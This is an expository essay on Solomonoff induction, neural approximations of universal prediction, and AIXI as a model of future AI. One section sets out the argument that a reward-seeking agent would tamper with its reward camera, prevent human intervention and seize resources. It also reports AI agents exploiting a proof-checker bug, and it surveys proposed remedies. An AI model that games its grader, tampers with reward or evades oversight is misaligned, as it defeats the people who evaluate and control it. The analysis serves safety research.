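Solomonoff's predictor M would have to go through all programs again for every prediction. A neural network can do much of this work in advance. It is a function with many adjustable parameters, which training changes in small steps until the function predicts its training data well. If the data come from random programs, the network with the lowest possible average loss is a time-limited version of M. Large language models learn to predict human text in the same way. Some researchers think these models also approximate M, while others think the models only pick up statistical patterns.

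### Why prediction training leads to a mixture

Suppose we train a network on 800 sequences of bits, half from a source that prints only ones and half from a fair coin, with no labels to distinguish them. About 600 sequences begin with a 1, including all 400 from the first source and about 200 from the coin. The network therefore minimises its log loss on the first bit by giving a 1 a probability of 600/800, or 75%. About 500 of those 600 sequences continue with another 1, so after a 1 the best probability is about 83%. After five ones it is 98%, and after any zero it is 50%, since only the coin produces zeros.

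A Bayesian who gave the two sources equal prior probability would make the same predictions. More generally, for any collection of sources, if each source ν supplies a share $w_\nu$ of the training sequences, the predictor with the lowest average log loss is the mixture ξ that gives each ν the prior weight $w_\nu$.

The parameters stay fixed after training, so the network adapts to each new sequence only by reading it, as when its prediction rises from 75% to 98% in the example. Researchers call this in-context learning.

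In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) use this result to train a network to approximate M. They generate random programs, run them and train the network on the output. If each program's bits are chosen by coin toss, its share of the training data equals its weight in M, so they don't have to calculate M.

Some programs run for ever, so the method needs limits: L bits of program, s steps of running time and n symbols of output. The network's target is then

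$$M_{s,L,n}(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,\ell(p)\le L,\;U^s(p)=x\ldots}2^{-\ell(p)},$$

where $U^s(p)$ is what the machine has printed after s steps, and x has at most n symbols. This approaches M from below as the limits grow. With fixed limits it is computable, so by Putnam's argument some computable sequence defeats it. Reaching even this target takes unlimited data, a network that can represent the mixture and a training method that finds it, which Grau-Moya and colleagues call unrealistic assumptions.

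### Training on random programs

Their programs are written in a variant of BF, the eight-instruction language of the AIQ test. The variant has seven instructions and 17 output symbols. Each program was limited to 1,000 steps, 200 memory cells and 256 printed symbols. Many programs print fewer symbols, and the training ignores everything after the output ends. The target is therefore the rescaled form of M, whose probabilities add up to one.

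Most random programs are uninteresting. When some programs were sampled more often than they would be by coin tosses, the share of interesting ones rose by a factor of 137. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the altered sampling still gives a universal prior, but for a different reference machine. The main condition is that every finite program keeps a positive probability.

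The experiments used five kinds of network. Recurrent networks read one symbol at a time and carry forward a summary of what they have read. LSTMs are recurrent networks with a more durable memory. Two other kinds add a stack or a tape to a recurrent network. Transformers, the basis of today's language models, can look back at all the earlier symbols directly. Each kind came in three sizes and was trained on 64 million sequences.

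Nobody can calculate M to check the results, so Grau-Moya and colleagues also trained networks on a problem with a known answer. They generated sequences from random context trees, for which context tree weighting is the best possible predictor. The largest transformers and LSTMs matched it almost exactly. Ordinary training can therefore produce a Bayesian mixture over very many hypotheses, at least when they are context trees.

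Larger networks predicted the output of random programs better, and all of them beat an upper bound on M's loss. The bound counts only one program for each sequence, a shortened version of the one that generated it. It is therefore loose, and a network can beat it while still being far from M.

Some of what the networks learned from programs carried over to other data. Transformers transferred best to a set of 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, but their gain in accuracy was small. LSTMs transferred best to the context-tree sequences.

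Transformers trained on sequences of 256 symbols did badly at 1,024 symbols, on both context-tree sequences and the algorithmic tasks. LSTMs did better on the longer context-tree sequences. M's regret bound holds at any length, so these transformers had at best learned to imitate a mixture on short sequences.

Running time is another limit. A program may compute for hundreds of steps before it prints its next symbol, but a network passes each symbol through a fixed number of layers. Simulating s steps directly would take about s layers. Transformers can sometimes find shortcuts that need fewer layers, and a model that writes out intermediate reasoning gets more steps.

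### Small average error, large error on one task

Even a well-trained network only comes close to its target. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, ask how much of the mixture's guarantee survives. They write η for the network's extra log loss compared with the exact mixture ξ, added up over a whole sequence and averaged over the training distribution. For a source μ with training share w, they add up the expected squared differences between the network's probabilities and the true ones. They prove that this total error S satisfies

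$$S\;\le\;1.1\left(\log_2\frac1w+\frac{\eta}{w}\right).$$

The first term applies to the exact mixture too, because the source is not known in advance. The second comes from the approximation and can be enormous. If the target is M, the share w is about 2^(−K(μ)), so the second term can grow like η × 2^(K(μ)). Li and Teng show that for infinitely many sources, no bound can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

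Suppose one task makes up one in 2²⁰ training sequences, about one in a million, and begins with an opening that no other source produces. After the opening, the exact mixture predicts each bit with certainty. Suppose also that a network matches the mixture everywhere except in the 1,000 steps after this opening, where it assigns probability ½ to both 0 and 1. The network loses 1,000 bits on this task, but its average loss over the training distribution rises by only 1,000/2²⁰, or about 0.001 bits, which would be hard to notice.

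The approximation adds little error on average. Li and Teng prove that the extra squared error, averaged over sources in proportion to their training shares, is at most 0.69η. They suggest that this helps explain why language models can score well on broad benchmarks but still fail at rare tasks. The theorem shows only that such failures are compatible with a low average loss, not that real training concentrates a network's errors on rare tasks.

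A further theorem covers tests whose mix of tasks differs from the training data. If no source is more than C times as common in the test as in training, the extra error, compared with an ideal predictor for the test mix, is at most

$$0.69\left(\sqrt{\log_2 C}+\sqrt{C\eta}\right)^2.$$

If a family of tasks makes up a thousandth of the training data and a network has η = 1, the bound when we test only on that family is about 840. Raising the family's share to a tenth lowers the bound to about 17, provided the network still comes within one bit of the new mixture. This is a reason to add examples of rare but important tasks to the training data.

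By the same theorem, the choice of reference machine matters more for an approximate predictor than for M. If programs for two machines can be translated with c extra bits, switching machines adds about c bits to the bound for M. For an approximate predictor, the bound also contains a term of up to 4ᶜη, so ten bits of translation, which make little difference to M, could multiply the effect of the approximation error by about a million.

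Li and Teng also look for ways to protect rare tasks. They consider training on the square of a sequence's total log loss, which gives large failures more weight. The penalty for a rare source then grows only as the square root of η/w, where η is now the excess in this squared loss. They have proved bounds for this method but have not tested it on a network.

### Learning which programs to train on

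Training on a fixed distribution over programs also wastes computing power. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) drew 164 million programs from a prior that favours short ones and searched the programs' output for five simple families of number sequences. They found arithmetic sequences but no Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic or cubic ones.

They therefore trained two transformers together. The generator writes programs in a language similar to BF, and the learner is trained to predict the programs' output. The generator's reward depends on how useful a program is to the learner at that moment.

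Difficulty turned out to be the wrong measure of usefulness, because adding random bytes makes any output hard to predict without making it more instructive. Cowsik and colleagues instead compare the direction in which a new output would change the learner's parameters with the direction of their overall change over the second half of training so far. A program receives a high reward if its output would cause a substantial change along the same line. They expect material the learner has mastered to cause almost no change, and noise to cause changes in unrelated directions. A penalty keeps the generator close to the original prior over programs.

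With this method, Fibonacci sequences appeared by round 512, whereas the fixed prior would have needed more than 53,000 rounds on average. Later versions of the generator also produced data with more epiplexity, the measure of learnable structure that Finzi and colleagues proposed.

Cowsik and colleagues then tested the learner on real-world data, including text, images, speech and melodies. Neither network had trained on such data, although the researchers used web text and DNA sequences to choose settings such as the learning rate. The learner's loss fell predictably as they used more computing power. A learner trained on the fixed prior improved much more slowly. Training on artificial grammars worked better for text and code, but worse for images, music and speech.

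The learner also became able to do new tasks from examples. In one test, it saw pairs of numbers with their sums and had to add a new pair. At first, it guessed common values or copied earlier ones. After about four examples, it added the lower four binary digits correctly, and after eight, it added the upper four correctly as well. Networks trained on the fixed prior showed little of this ability.

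These results suggest that the distribution over programs matters greatly when computing power is limited, even if many distributions lead to universal prediction in the limit. By the theorem of Grau-Moya and colleagues, using a generator that never rules out a program can be seen as choosing a reference machine. That correspondence is only approximate here, because the generator has a maximum program length and keeps changing during training. The networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, so it is unknown whether the method works at the scale of modern language models. A network also cannot learn particular facts about our world from this method, however long it runs.

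### The case that language models are statistical compressors

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, argue that training a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) does not amount to Solomonoff induction. Log loss measures how well the model's predictions match the training data and includes no preference for short programs. When Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on program output, that preference came from how they sampled the programs. Nobody samples human text this way, so a low loss on text does not show that a model weights explanations by program length.

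This limited point is correct, and Grau-Moya and colleagues can accept it, since their own proof depends on where the data come from. Zenil and colleagues also accept that a network could learn to imitate M. They mainly dispute Wan and Mei's stronger claim that training a language model is itself a way of approximating Solomonoff's prior.

Wan and Mei start from the fact that a language model can compress text. A program containing the model and a compressed code can reconstruct the text. As the model's loss falls, the code gets shorter and the program gains weight in M. But M also includes the weight of every other program that prints the same text, so the weight of the model's programs is only a lower bound on M. The model's predictions need not resemble M's unless the other programs add little. Zenil and colleagues point out that a later version of Wan and Mei's work states as an assumption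 that the other programs add little.

In one of their experiments, Zenil and colleagues listed 11,250 simple rules for generating bits and chose 48 of them as targets. Each predictor saw the first 16 bits of a target's output and had to predict the next 64. The last column shows the number of targets for which each predictor got all 64 bits right.

| Predictor | Correct bits | Exact continuations |
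|---|---|---|
| Mixture of matching rules, equal weights | 74.8% | 8 of 48 |
| Mixture weighted by another complexity estimate | 71.7% | 18 of 48 |
| Mixture weighted by program length | 65.4% | 5 of 48 |
| Counting rule with an eight-bit context | 57.1% | 6 of 48 |
| Small transformer | 54.4% | 0 of 48 |
| Context tree weighting | 53.8% | 1 of 48 |

The methods that searched the list did best, but the right answer was always on the list. The transformer had only two layers and trained only on the same 16 bits, so the test is little evidence about networks that have already learned from millions of other sequences. Zenil and colleagues say that this transformer does not represent a leading language model. Weighting the rules equally also gave more correct bits than weighting them by program length. The advantage therefore seems to come from having a suitable list of rules, and the test does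 not support Solomonoff's weighting in particular.

In a second experiment, predictors started with eight bits and collected more evidence over 14 rounds. A predictor that trained on its own predictions stayed at about 54% accuracy, while one that chose which true bits to look up next reached 100%. This supports the paper's wider argument that a system cannot improve by confirming its own outputs, but it doesn't test whether language models approximate M.

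### Twenty-six language models on strings of digits

In their most direct test, Zenil and colleagues used 26 language models with between 0.8 and 35 billion parameters. They listed 177,591 programs that print the digits 0, 1 and 2. Some repeat a pattern of up to five digits, and the others calculate each digit from the previous one or two. The programs' description lengths ℓ range from 3.58 to 20.43 bits, so their weights 2^(−ℓ) differ by a factor of up to about 117,000. The researchers fed digit sequences to each model, recorded its probabilities for the three possible next digits, and rescaled them to add up to one.

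The comparison was a mixture that gives 10% of its weight to the Krichevsky–Trofimov code, a simple counting rule that predicts each digit from how often it has appeared. By the same argument as M's regret bound, the mixture's total loss can never exceed the counting rule's by more than log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. On each language model's worst sequence of 24 digits, the excess over the counting rule was 4.5 bits for the best model, 36.5 for the median and 128 for the worst.

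The 3.32-bit threshold follows from the choice of 10%. M is guaranteed to trail the counting rule by at most the length of the rule's program, which is almost certainly more than 3.32 bits on an ordinary reference machine, so M might fail this test as well. A better test is whether a model's deficit stops growing. Of six models followed for 256 digits, three settled at deficits between 7 and 13 bits, as a mixture that gave the counting rule a smaller weight would. The other three kept falling further behind, which is harder to reconcile with a fixed regret bound.

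The rescaling complicates even this comparison, because it discards the probability that models give to tokens other than the three digits. For one model, this was as much as 83% of the total. The three models that settled also lost the most probability this way, so their apparent success may be an artifact of the measurement.

Zenil and colleagues also tested whether each model's predictions could come from a mixture of the 177,591 programs under any weighting, and rejected this in 80 of 91 runs. They acknowledge that any model must fail this test if it gives some probability to sequences that none of the programs print. M would therefore fail too, because it gives such sequences some probability.

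Larger models did not clearly behave more like the length-weighted mixture. In one family they seemed to, but putting spaces between the digits removed much of this trend. In another family, larger models behaved less like the mixture. Additional training to follow instructions or to reason made little difference in the two families where the researchers could isolate its effect.

These measurements are evidence against the claim that the tested models predict strings of digits as well as a universal mixture should, but they do not show that the models rely only on surface statistics. Zenil and colleagues describe newer systems such as Fable and Astra as combining language models with explicit programs, and consider them better, though still limited, candidates for this kind of induction.

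### Evidence for a bias towards short programs

Program data alone cannot explain why a network predicts well on sequences it has never seen. With 17 symbols, there are about 410 million possible histories of just seven symbols, several times the number of training sequences used by Grau-Moya and colleagues. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that every learner needs a bias and note that this applies here too, so something in the network or its training must favour the right continuations.

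Several findings suggest that neural networks are biased towards simple functions. Gon Buzaglo and colleagues proved that, among all parameter settings of a wide network, a disproportionately large share compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute. If settings are drawn at random until one fits the data, the resulting function is therefore likely to be fairly simple. This agrees with experiments in which networks found by random search generalised well. Arthur Jacot showed that, under certain assumptions, a measure of the size of a network's parameters is closely related to the size of the smallest circuit that computes the same function. It is unclear whether ordinary training keeps this measure small.

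A bias towards narrow networks or small circuits does not imply a bias towards short programs, because a short program can repeat one operation a million times, while a circuit without loops may need a million copies of the part that performs it. Ebtekar and colleagues leave open whether the bias extends to all short programs and how much of it remains after practical training. Experiments on program output do not settle this either. Grau-Moya and colleagues found that networks have higher loss on the output of longer programs, but such programs also appear less often in the training data, which could produce the same result without any bias in the network.

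Testing the idea requires fixing a programming language, since any prior favours short descriptions in some language. It is difficult to choose one for testing a language model. Under the theorem about information vantage points, a program counts as short if it is short for someone who can already look up the model's training text. A model could do badly on arbitrary rules for digits and still favour explanations that are short in this sense.

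With the language fixed, researchers could compare sequences that look alike statistically but come from programs of very different lengths, as Zenil and colleagues recommend. For example, some short programs print bits that look like coin tosses in every simple test. A predictor with the proposed bias should eventually do better on such a program's output than on real coin tosses, if the program is fast and short enough to find by trying all programs of its length. The sequences would have to be new so that a model could not have memorised them. If larger networks with more training still predicted both kinds of sequence equally badly, that would be strong evidence against the bias.

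## AIXI as a model of future AI systems

Researchers who expect AI to surpass human intelligence have few exact descriptions of such systems, and AIXI is the most developed one. Some use it as the top of a scale of intelligence. Others use it to predict how a powerful agent would treat its own reward, or to try out safety methods. All of them have to draw conclusions about agents with limited computing power from an agent with unlimited computing power.

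### The top of the scale

*From AGI to ASI*, written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, defines two levels of intelligence below AIXI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and would need perhaps a tenth of the time. AIXI ranks above both because it has the highest possible Legg–Hutter score.

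Nothing on this scale makes the human level a natural stopping point, and some approximations of AIXI keep improving as they get more computing power. Software is also easy to copy and speed up. The paper concludes that AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence.

However, a system that improves in principle can improve extremely slowly. The paper estimates that effective compute, which combines better chips, higher spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. AIXItl needs about 2ˡt steps per action, so even if it could use all of that growth, its limit l on program length would rise by only log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits a year, or about four characters of text per decade. The paper acknowledges that such brute-force methods are of little practical interest and that progress depends on searching more cleverly.

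The paper is more hopeful about neural networks. Training on prediction can in principle lead to a universal predictor, and AIXI is such a predictor with planning added. A large pretrained model with good planning tools might therefore approach AIXI, and the paper identifies no fundamental theoretical obstacle to reaching ASI this way. It describes these arguments as neither complete nor conclusive. Nobody knows how far today's agents, or models trained with rewards, carry out the planning that AIXI's equation requires. The absence of an obstacle is also weak evidence, because exhaustive search faces no such obstacle in the limit either.

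One possible obstacle is the source of a model's concepts. According to the paper, a modern network whose training text contained only the science from before Newton would be highly unlikely to arrive at general relativity. AIXI doesn't need anyone else's concepts. If a computable theory predicts AIXI's raw observations well, AIXI's loss exceeds the theory's by at most about the length of the theory's program. That guarantee doesn't apply to a network that learns from human descriptions of the world.

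The paper also concedes that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems meant to be useful in ours. Suppose the shortest program for our world, with some task in it, takes 1,000 bits. The task then has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and a system could go from useless to perfect at it without any noticeable change in its score. A reference machine with short programs for the tasks people care about would fix this, but someone has to choose those tasks. Excluding all other tasks would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees. The paper therefore uses the score only as a loose guide.

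The paper also acknowledges that modern AI has mostly not come from this theory, and compares the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't tell anyone how to build a modern engine. Practical ASI may arrive before anyone has connected the theory to deep learning. The scale ranks agents but doesn't measure the distances between them, so we can't use it to determine how close today's systems are to any point on it.

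### Why a reward-seeker might cover the camera

Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that a sufficiently advanced agent that learns from rewards would probably take control of whatever delivers them. Cohen and Hutter retell the argument in The Decoder with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 showing how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward.

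Two explanations fit everything the agent has seen. Its reward may equal the number on the box, which is what the designers intended, or the number the camera records. To find out, the agent can hold a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. It then receives a reward of 1 whatever the box shows, which refutes the first explanation.

The test is worth making only if the agent looks far enough ahead. Suppose the agent earns 0.6 per step, gives the camera explanation a probability of one in a thousand, and would lose at most one step's reward by testing it. If the camera explanation is right, the paper gains the agent an extra 0.4 at every later step. The test is then worth making if more than about 1,500 steps remain, ignoring the risk that somebody notices and switches the agent off.

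An agent that covers the camera and does nothing else can expect people to intervene, so it does better if it first makes sure they can't. It can always use more energy to reduce the remaining risk to the camera a little further, and Cohen and Hutter argue that it would end up competing with people for all the usable energy on Earth.

Cohen goes through the six assumptions behind this in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. The right-hand column is a rough judgement of how well each one fits language models after training.

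| Assumption | Does it hold for trained language models? |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people would | Partly. Models can reason about how someone will grade a task, but most get no reward once training is over |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and knows what information is worth | Partly. Agents carry out long tasks, but robust planning is still a weakness |
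| It has no overwhelming initial bias towards the intended explanation | Unknown |
| Experiments are cheap | Often true with automatic graders, less so in short episodes |
| Some course of action would give it lasting control of its reward | Not shown, and dependent on what the model can access |
| It beats weaker opponents whenever winning is possible | True in some narrow tasks, not in general |

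The third assumption may matter most. Cohen thinks it fails for a chess program, because "I get reward for winning" is far simpler than a theory about a computer on Earth that evaluates chess games. A system that already has to understand cameras and computers for its work can form the second kind of theory with little added complexity. Language models understand cameras and computers, but they have also read a lot about what people mean by their instructions, which may favour the intended explanation.

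Telling the agent which rewards don't count is hard. Suppose the designers cover the camera themselves a few times and press a button meaning "ignore this one". The camera explanation still fits with a small amendment, that reward is what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button. Cohen would like research on whether enough amendments of this kind could make the camera explanation too complicated for the agent to consider.

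All six assumptions presuppose that the agent is trying to get reward. Alex Turner's post "Reward is not the optimization target" disputes this. Training uses reward to select among agents, but the selected agent need not know about the reward, just as a dog picked from a litter by a breeder need not know it was being judged. Cohen replies that some tasks require an agent to work out what counts as success while it acts. A player who faces one unfamiliar video game after another has to treat something on the screen, such as the score, as evidence about the goal. An assistant might treat a user's "perfect, that's great" in the same way. Either agent could then interfere with the evidence. This is a good argument about agents that keep learning what their goal is, but it is weaker for a model that has fixed parameters and sees no reward during use.

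There is some evidence that language models interfere with grading. *From AGI to ASI* describes a 2026 case study by Paglieri and colleagues, in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. But several agents pointed out the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. The cheating fits the prediction about reward-seekers, but the boycott doesn't fit it well unless those agents expected to gain by it.

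Designers can also try to make one of the assumptions false. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, studied when an agent has a reason to tamper. An agent that judges possible futures by its present reward function has no reason to rewrite that function, although it may still gain by feeding the function false data, as with the piece of paper. Cohen's suggestions include agents that care only about the next hour or so. For such an agent, an experiment uses up too much of the time that matters, and an hour is very little time in which to take over the world. (It might, though, be long enough to break the clock that ends the hour.)

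Another suggestion is to make the agent pessimistic, so that it judges each plan by whichever of its most plausible world models predicts the least reward. If every model predicts a reward of 0.5 per step for a familiar action, and one predicts that a new action will give none, the agent chooses the familiar one. Cohen and Hutter's 2020 version also lets a human mentor act occasionally. They proved that the agent eventually performs at least about as well as the mentor, and that with enough pessimism it is unlikely to cause a kind of event that has never happened before.

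### Testing safety proposals on ideal agents

The forum post *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* says that researchers on the foundations of agency often use AIXI as a negative example, and names Cohen as an exception. In July 2026, Wyeth announced AIXI Labs, a small London-based non-profit that shares Cohen's position. Its core team is Wyeth, Hutter and Ebtekar. The organisation plans to analyse risks and remedies mathematically for variants of AIXI, then apply the most promising remedies to agents built on language models.

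Part of AIXI Labs' case concerns traps, which are mistakes an agent cannot undo. Many textbook theorems assume that an agent can recover from any mistake. According to AIXI Labs, these theorems do not address the central question, which is how to teach an agent to act competently for people without letting it corrupt the teaching. The question can at least be asked about AIXI, because its worlds include irreversible mistakes. The organisation draws heavily on Cohen's cautious agents, but it also wants to look for ways its own remedies fail and to give scientists stronger evidence about the danger.

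The founders believe that agents trained by reward over long periods come to resemble some version of AIXI as they get more powerful. They say this claim still needs to be made rigorous, and that they are unsure how close the resemblance would be. Wyeth provisionally takes the more modest position that AIXI is the simplest model in which the problems of aligning a superintelligence appear.

A commenter under the announcement objects at length to the stronger belief. The commenter accepts that one can define a series of agents that approaches AIXI, but sees little reason to think that ordinary training produces such a series. AIXI's goal is the reward itself, whereas developers use reward as a signal of what they want, so they are solving a different problem.

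Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 whenever a camera sees a clean floor, and it holds up a photograph of a clean floor to the camera. A robot whose goal is reward would learn that the photograph works, but one that treats reward only as evidence of what its owner wants would learn nothing from the 1, because it knows the camera saw a photograph. The commenter would model training as an assistance game, in which an agent tries to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing them and uses the person's behaviour as evidence of what they are.

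The 2022 paper argues that the same problem arises in assistance games, because the clues also reach the agent through physical hardware. The commenter answers that people get all their information through their eyes and ears and still learn what others want. Neither point settles the matter, because the owner's past behaviour may fit both "wants a clean floor" and "wants the camera to report one". What the agent concludes then depends on which hypothesis it favoured to begin with. For a trained model, that depends on how such models generalise, which we can't work out from AIXI's equation.

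The commenter also offers an explanation for why developers pretrain models on human text and then reward them for fairly short episodes, through a channel that the models can't easily reach. Short episodes are easier to judge, and pretraining may make it easier to predict what a model will learn from the judgements. If developers move to longer tasks, they will still need rewards that convey what they want. As evidence for the AIXI picture, the commenter would like to see a series of agents that get steadily better at assistance games until one starts to ignore the signal.

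The team's replies in the thread address other comments but not this objection. Asked about the danger of building a working AIXI variant, the team says that it studies theoretical variants in order to transfer the safety arguments, and that it would, if anything, advise against training language models to be more like AIXI. One reply calls language models the best known approximation of AIXI. That claim is easiest to defend for prediction, though even there the evidence is mixed, and it does not show that the models pursue reward.

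### The best program for a given machine

AIXI's world waits while AIXI thinks. In their 1995 paper *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed an ideal for agents whose world doesn't wait. Fix a machine M and a class of environments E, and look at all the programs that can run on M. The bounded-optimal program is

$$p^*=\arg\max_{p\in\mathcal{P}_M}V(p,M,E),$$

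where V is the score that p achieves in E when it runs on M at M's actual speed. A machine with finite memory holds only finitely many programs, so a best one always exists.

Russell and Subramanian give the example of a machine that sorts letters by reading handwritten postcodes. Suppose a quick program takes 0.2 seconds to read a postcode and is right 90% of the time, while a careful one takes 2 seconds and is right 99% of the time. If each letter has to leave after one second, the quick program sorts 90% of letters correctly and the careful one sorts none. On a machine three times as fast, the careful program finishes in time and is the better choice. If half the letters leave after one second and half after three, the best plan on the original machine is to run the quick program and then the careful one, which sorts 94.5% correctly. AIXI's theory cannot express any of this because its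 equation leaves out the time an agent spends on a decision.

Finding the exact best program is usually hopeless, so Russell and Subramanian define a looser standard. A program is asymptotically bounded optimal if, for some fixed k, running it on a machine k times as fast does at least as well as running the best program on the original machine, in all sufficiently complex environments. When the deadline is unknown, one can run programs designed for 1 second, 2 seconds, 4 seconds and so on in turn, and keep the latest answer. The last run to finish had at least about a quarter of the elapsed time, so a machine four times as fast makes up for not knowing the deadline.

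That factor of four is much smaller than the factor of 2ˡ by which AIXItl is slower than the policies it competes with. Part of the difference arises because Russell and Subramanian's method requires the designer to supply a particular class of environments and good programs for each fixed deadline, while AIXItl needs neither. Training a neural network is arguably closer to Russell and Subramanian's picture, since developers fix the hardware and the data and then search for parameters that score well, but nothing guarantees that they find the best ones.

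### Beliefs about unfinished calculations

AIXI can also work out too much mathematics to be a realistic model of future AI systems. If it has observed the first million digits of π, it is almost certain of the next one, because it has already run every program that prints them. An agent without time to calculate that digit should give each possible value a probability of about 10%. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this, because the correct value follows from the axioms of mathematics and must therefore have probability 1.

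*From AGI to ASI* lists logical induction as one of the frameworks motivated by AIXI's limitations. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced it in *Logical Induction* (2016) to describe good beliefs about mathematics for a reasoner who hasn't finished deducing. They treat probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true. Each day, a program sets a price for every statement it considers, while an ordinary theorem prover slowly works through the consequences of the axioms.

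The prices are good if no trader can exploit them. A trader is a strategy computable in polynomial time, and it exploits the market if its possible profits grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. Suppose a statement costs $0.30 and its negation $0.50. A trader who buys both pays $0.80 for a pair worth $1 in any consistent world, and can repeat this every day the gap remains. To prevent this, the two prices must eventually add up to $1.

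Garrabrant and colleagues show that a computable program can meet this condition, and they derive several other properties from it. If a simple program lists one theorem a day, the price of each day's theorem approaches 1, even if the proofs take far longer than a day to find. For digits of π that are too slow to calculate in time, the price of each possible value settles near 10%, provided that no fast trader can find a pattern in the digits. The market can't solve the halting problem, but it comes to put a low price on the claim that a program that runs for ever will halt within any given computable time limit. Its prices for claims about its own current beliefs also become accurate, whereas the worlds AIXI considers can't contain AIXI itself.

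The theory keeps most of Solomonoff induction's predictive power. For bits that the axioms don't determine, the limiting prices assign every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that M assigns it, so their log loss exceeds M's by at most a constant.

Logical induction has drawbacks similar to AIXItl's. The market takes enormously longer to compute than any of the traders it has to withstand, and most of the theorems describe what happens eventually, without useful bounds on when. Logical induction also deals only with belief. An agent would still need a rule for choosing actions and a way to decide how long to think about each choice, which is the problem bounded optimality starts from.

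### One theorem and all theorems

Arguments about superintelligence often appeal to impossibility results, such as the halting theorem or the presumed hardness of NP problems. These results concern infinite families of questions. For any single yes-or-no question, either a trivial program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" gives the right answer. The halting theorem therefore can't show that a particular question is impossible to answer.

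The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems is whether a smooth flow can break down. In 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that it can when a force acts on the fluid. *From AGI to ASI* lists this proof among results that today's best models can reach only with large amounts of money and computing power. Blind search would need vastly more, since even a computer with the mass of the Earth could never search beyond very short programs.

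The models didn't have to search blindly, because they had learned from a large body of human mathematics. Their success doesn't contradict the theorems about the general problem. Some statements have no proof, and others have a shortest proof that is too long for any computer, but nobody could have used a general theorem to show beforehand that this problem wasn't one of them.

*From AGI to ASI* makes the same point with chess. Perfect play would require searching a game tree that is far too large for any computer, yet programs play better than any person by searching a tiny part of it. Showing that a problem is beyond a superintelligence would require a proof that even good approximate solutions take too much computation, and such proofs are much rarer. Johan Håstad found one for lists of conditions in which each condition names three options and requires at least one of them. Random choices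 satisfy seven eighths of the conditions on average. Håstad proved that if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee noticeably more, even when all the conditions can be satisfied at once. But this result, too, is about the hardest lists, and many lists that come up in practice are easy.

The quality of an approximation is hard to predict. Two strings of a million bits can each have a shortest program of 1,000 bits, yet a 100-bit model of one may capture the main pattern and leave only about 900 bits unexplained, while a 900-bit model of the other may still leave nearly a million. Nikolai Vereshchagin and Paul Vitányi proved in 2004 that both kinds of string exist, and no program can tell in general which kind it has been given. The paper therefore recommends measuring first and using theory as a supplement. Scaling laws, which extrapolate a model's average error from smaller models,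 have often worked well, but average error doesn't show which open problem will be solved next.
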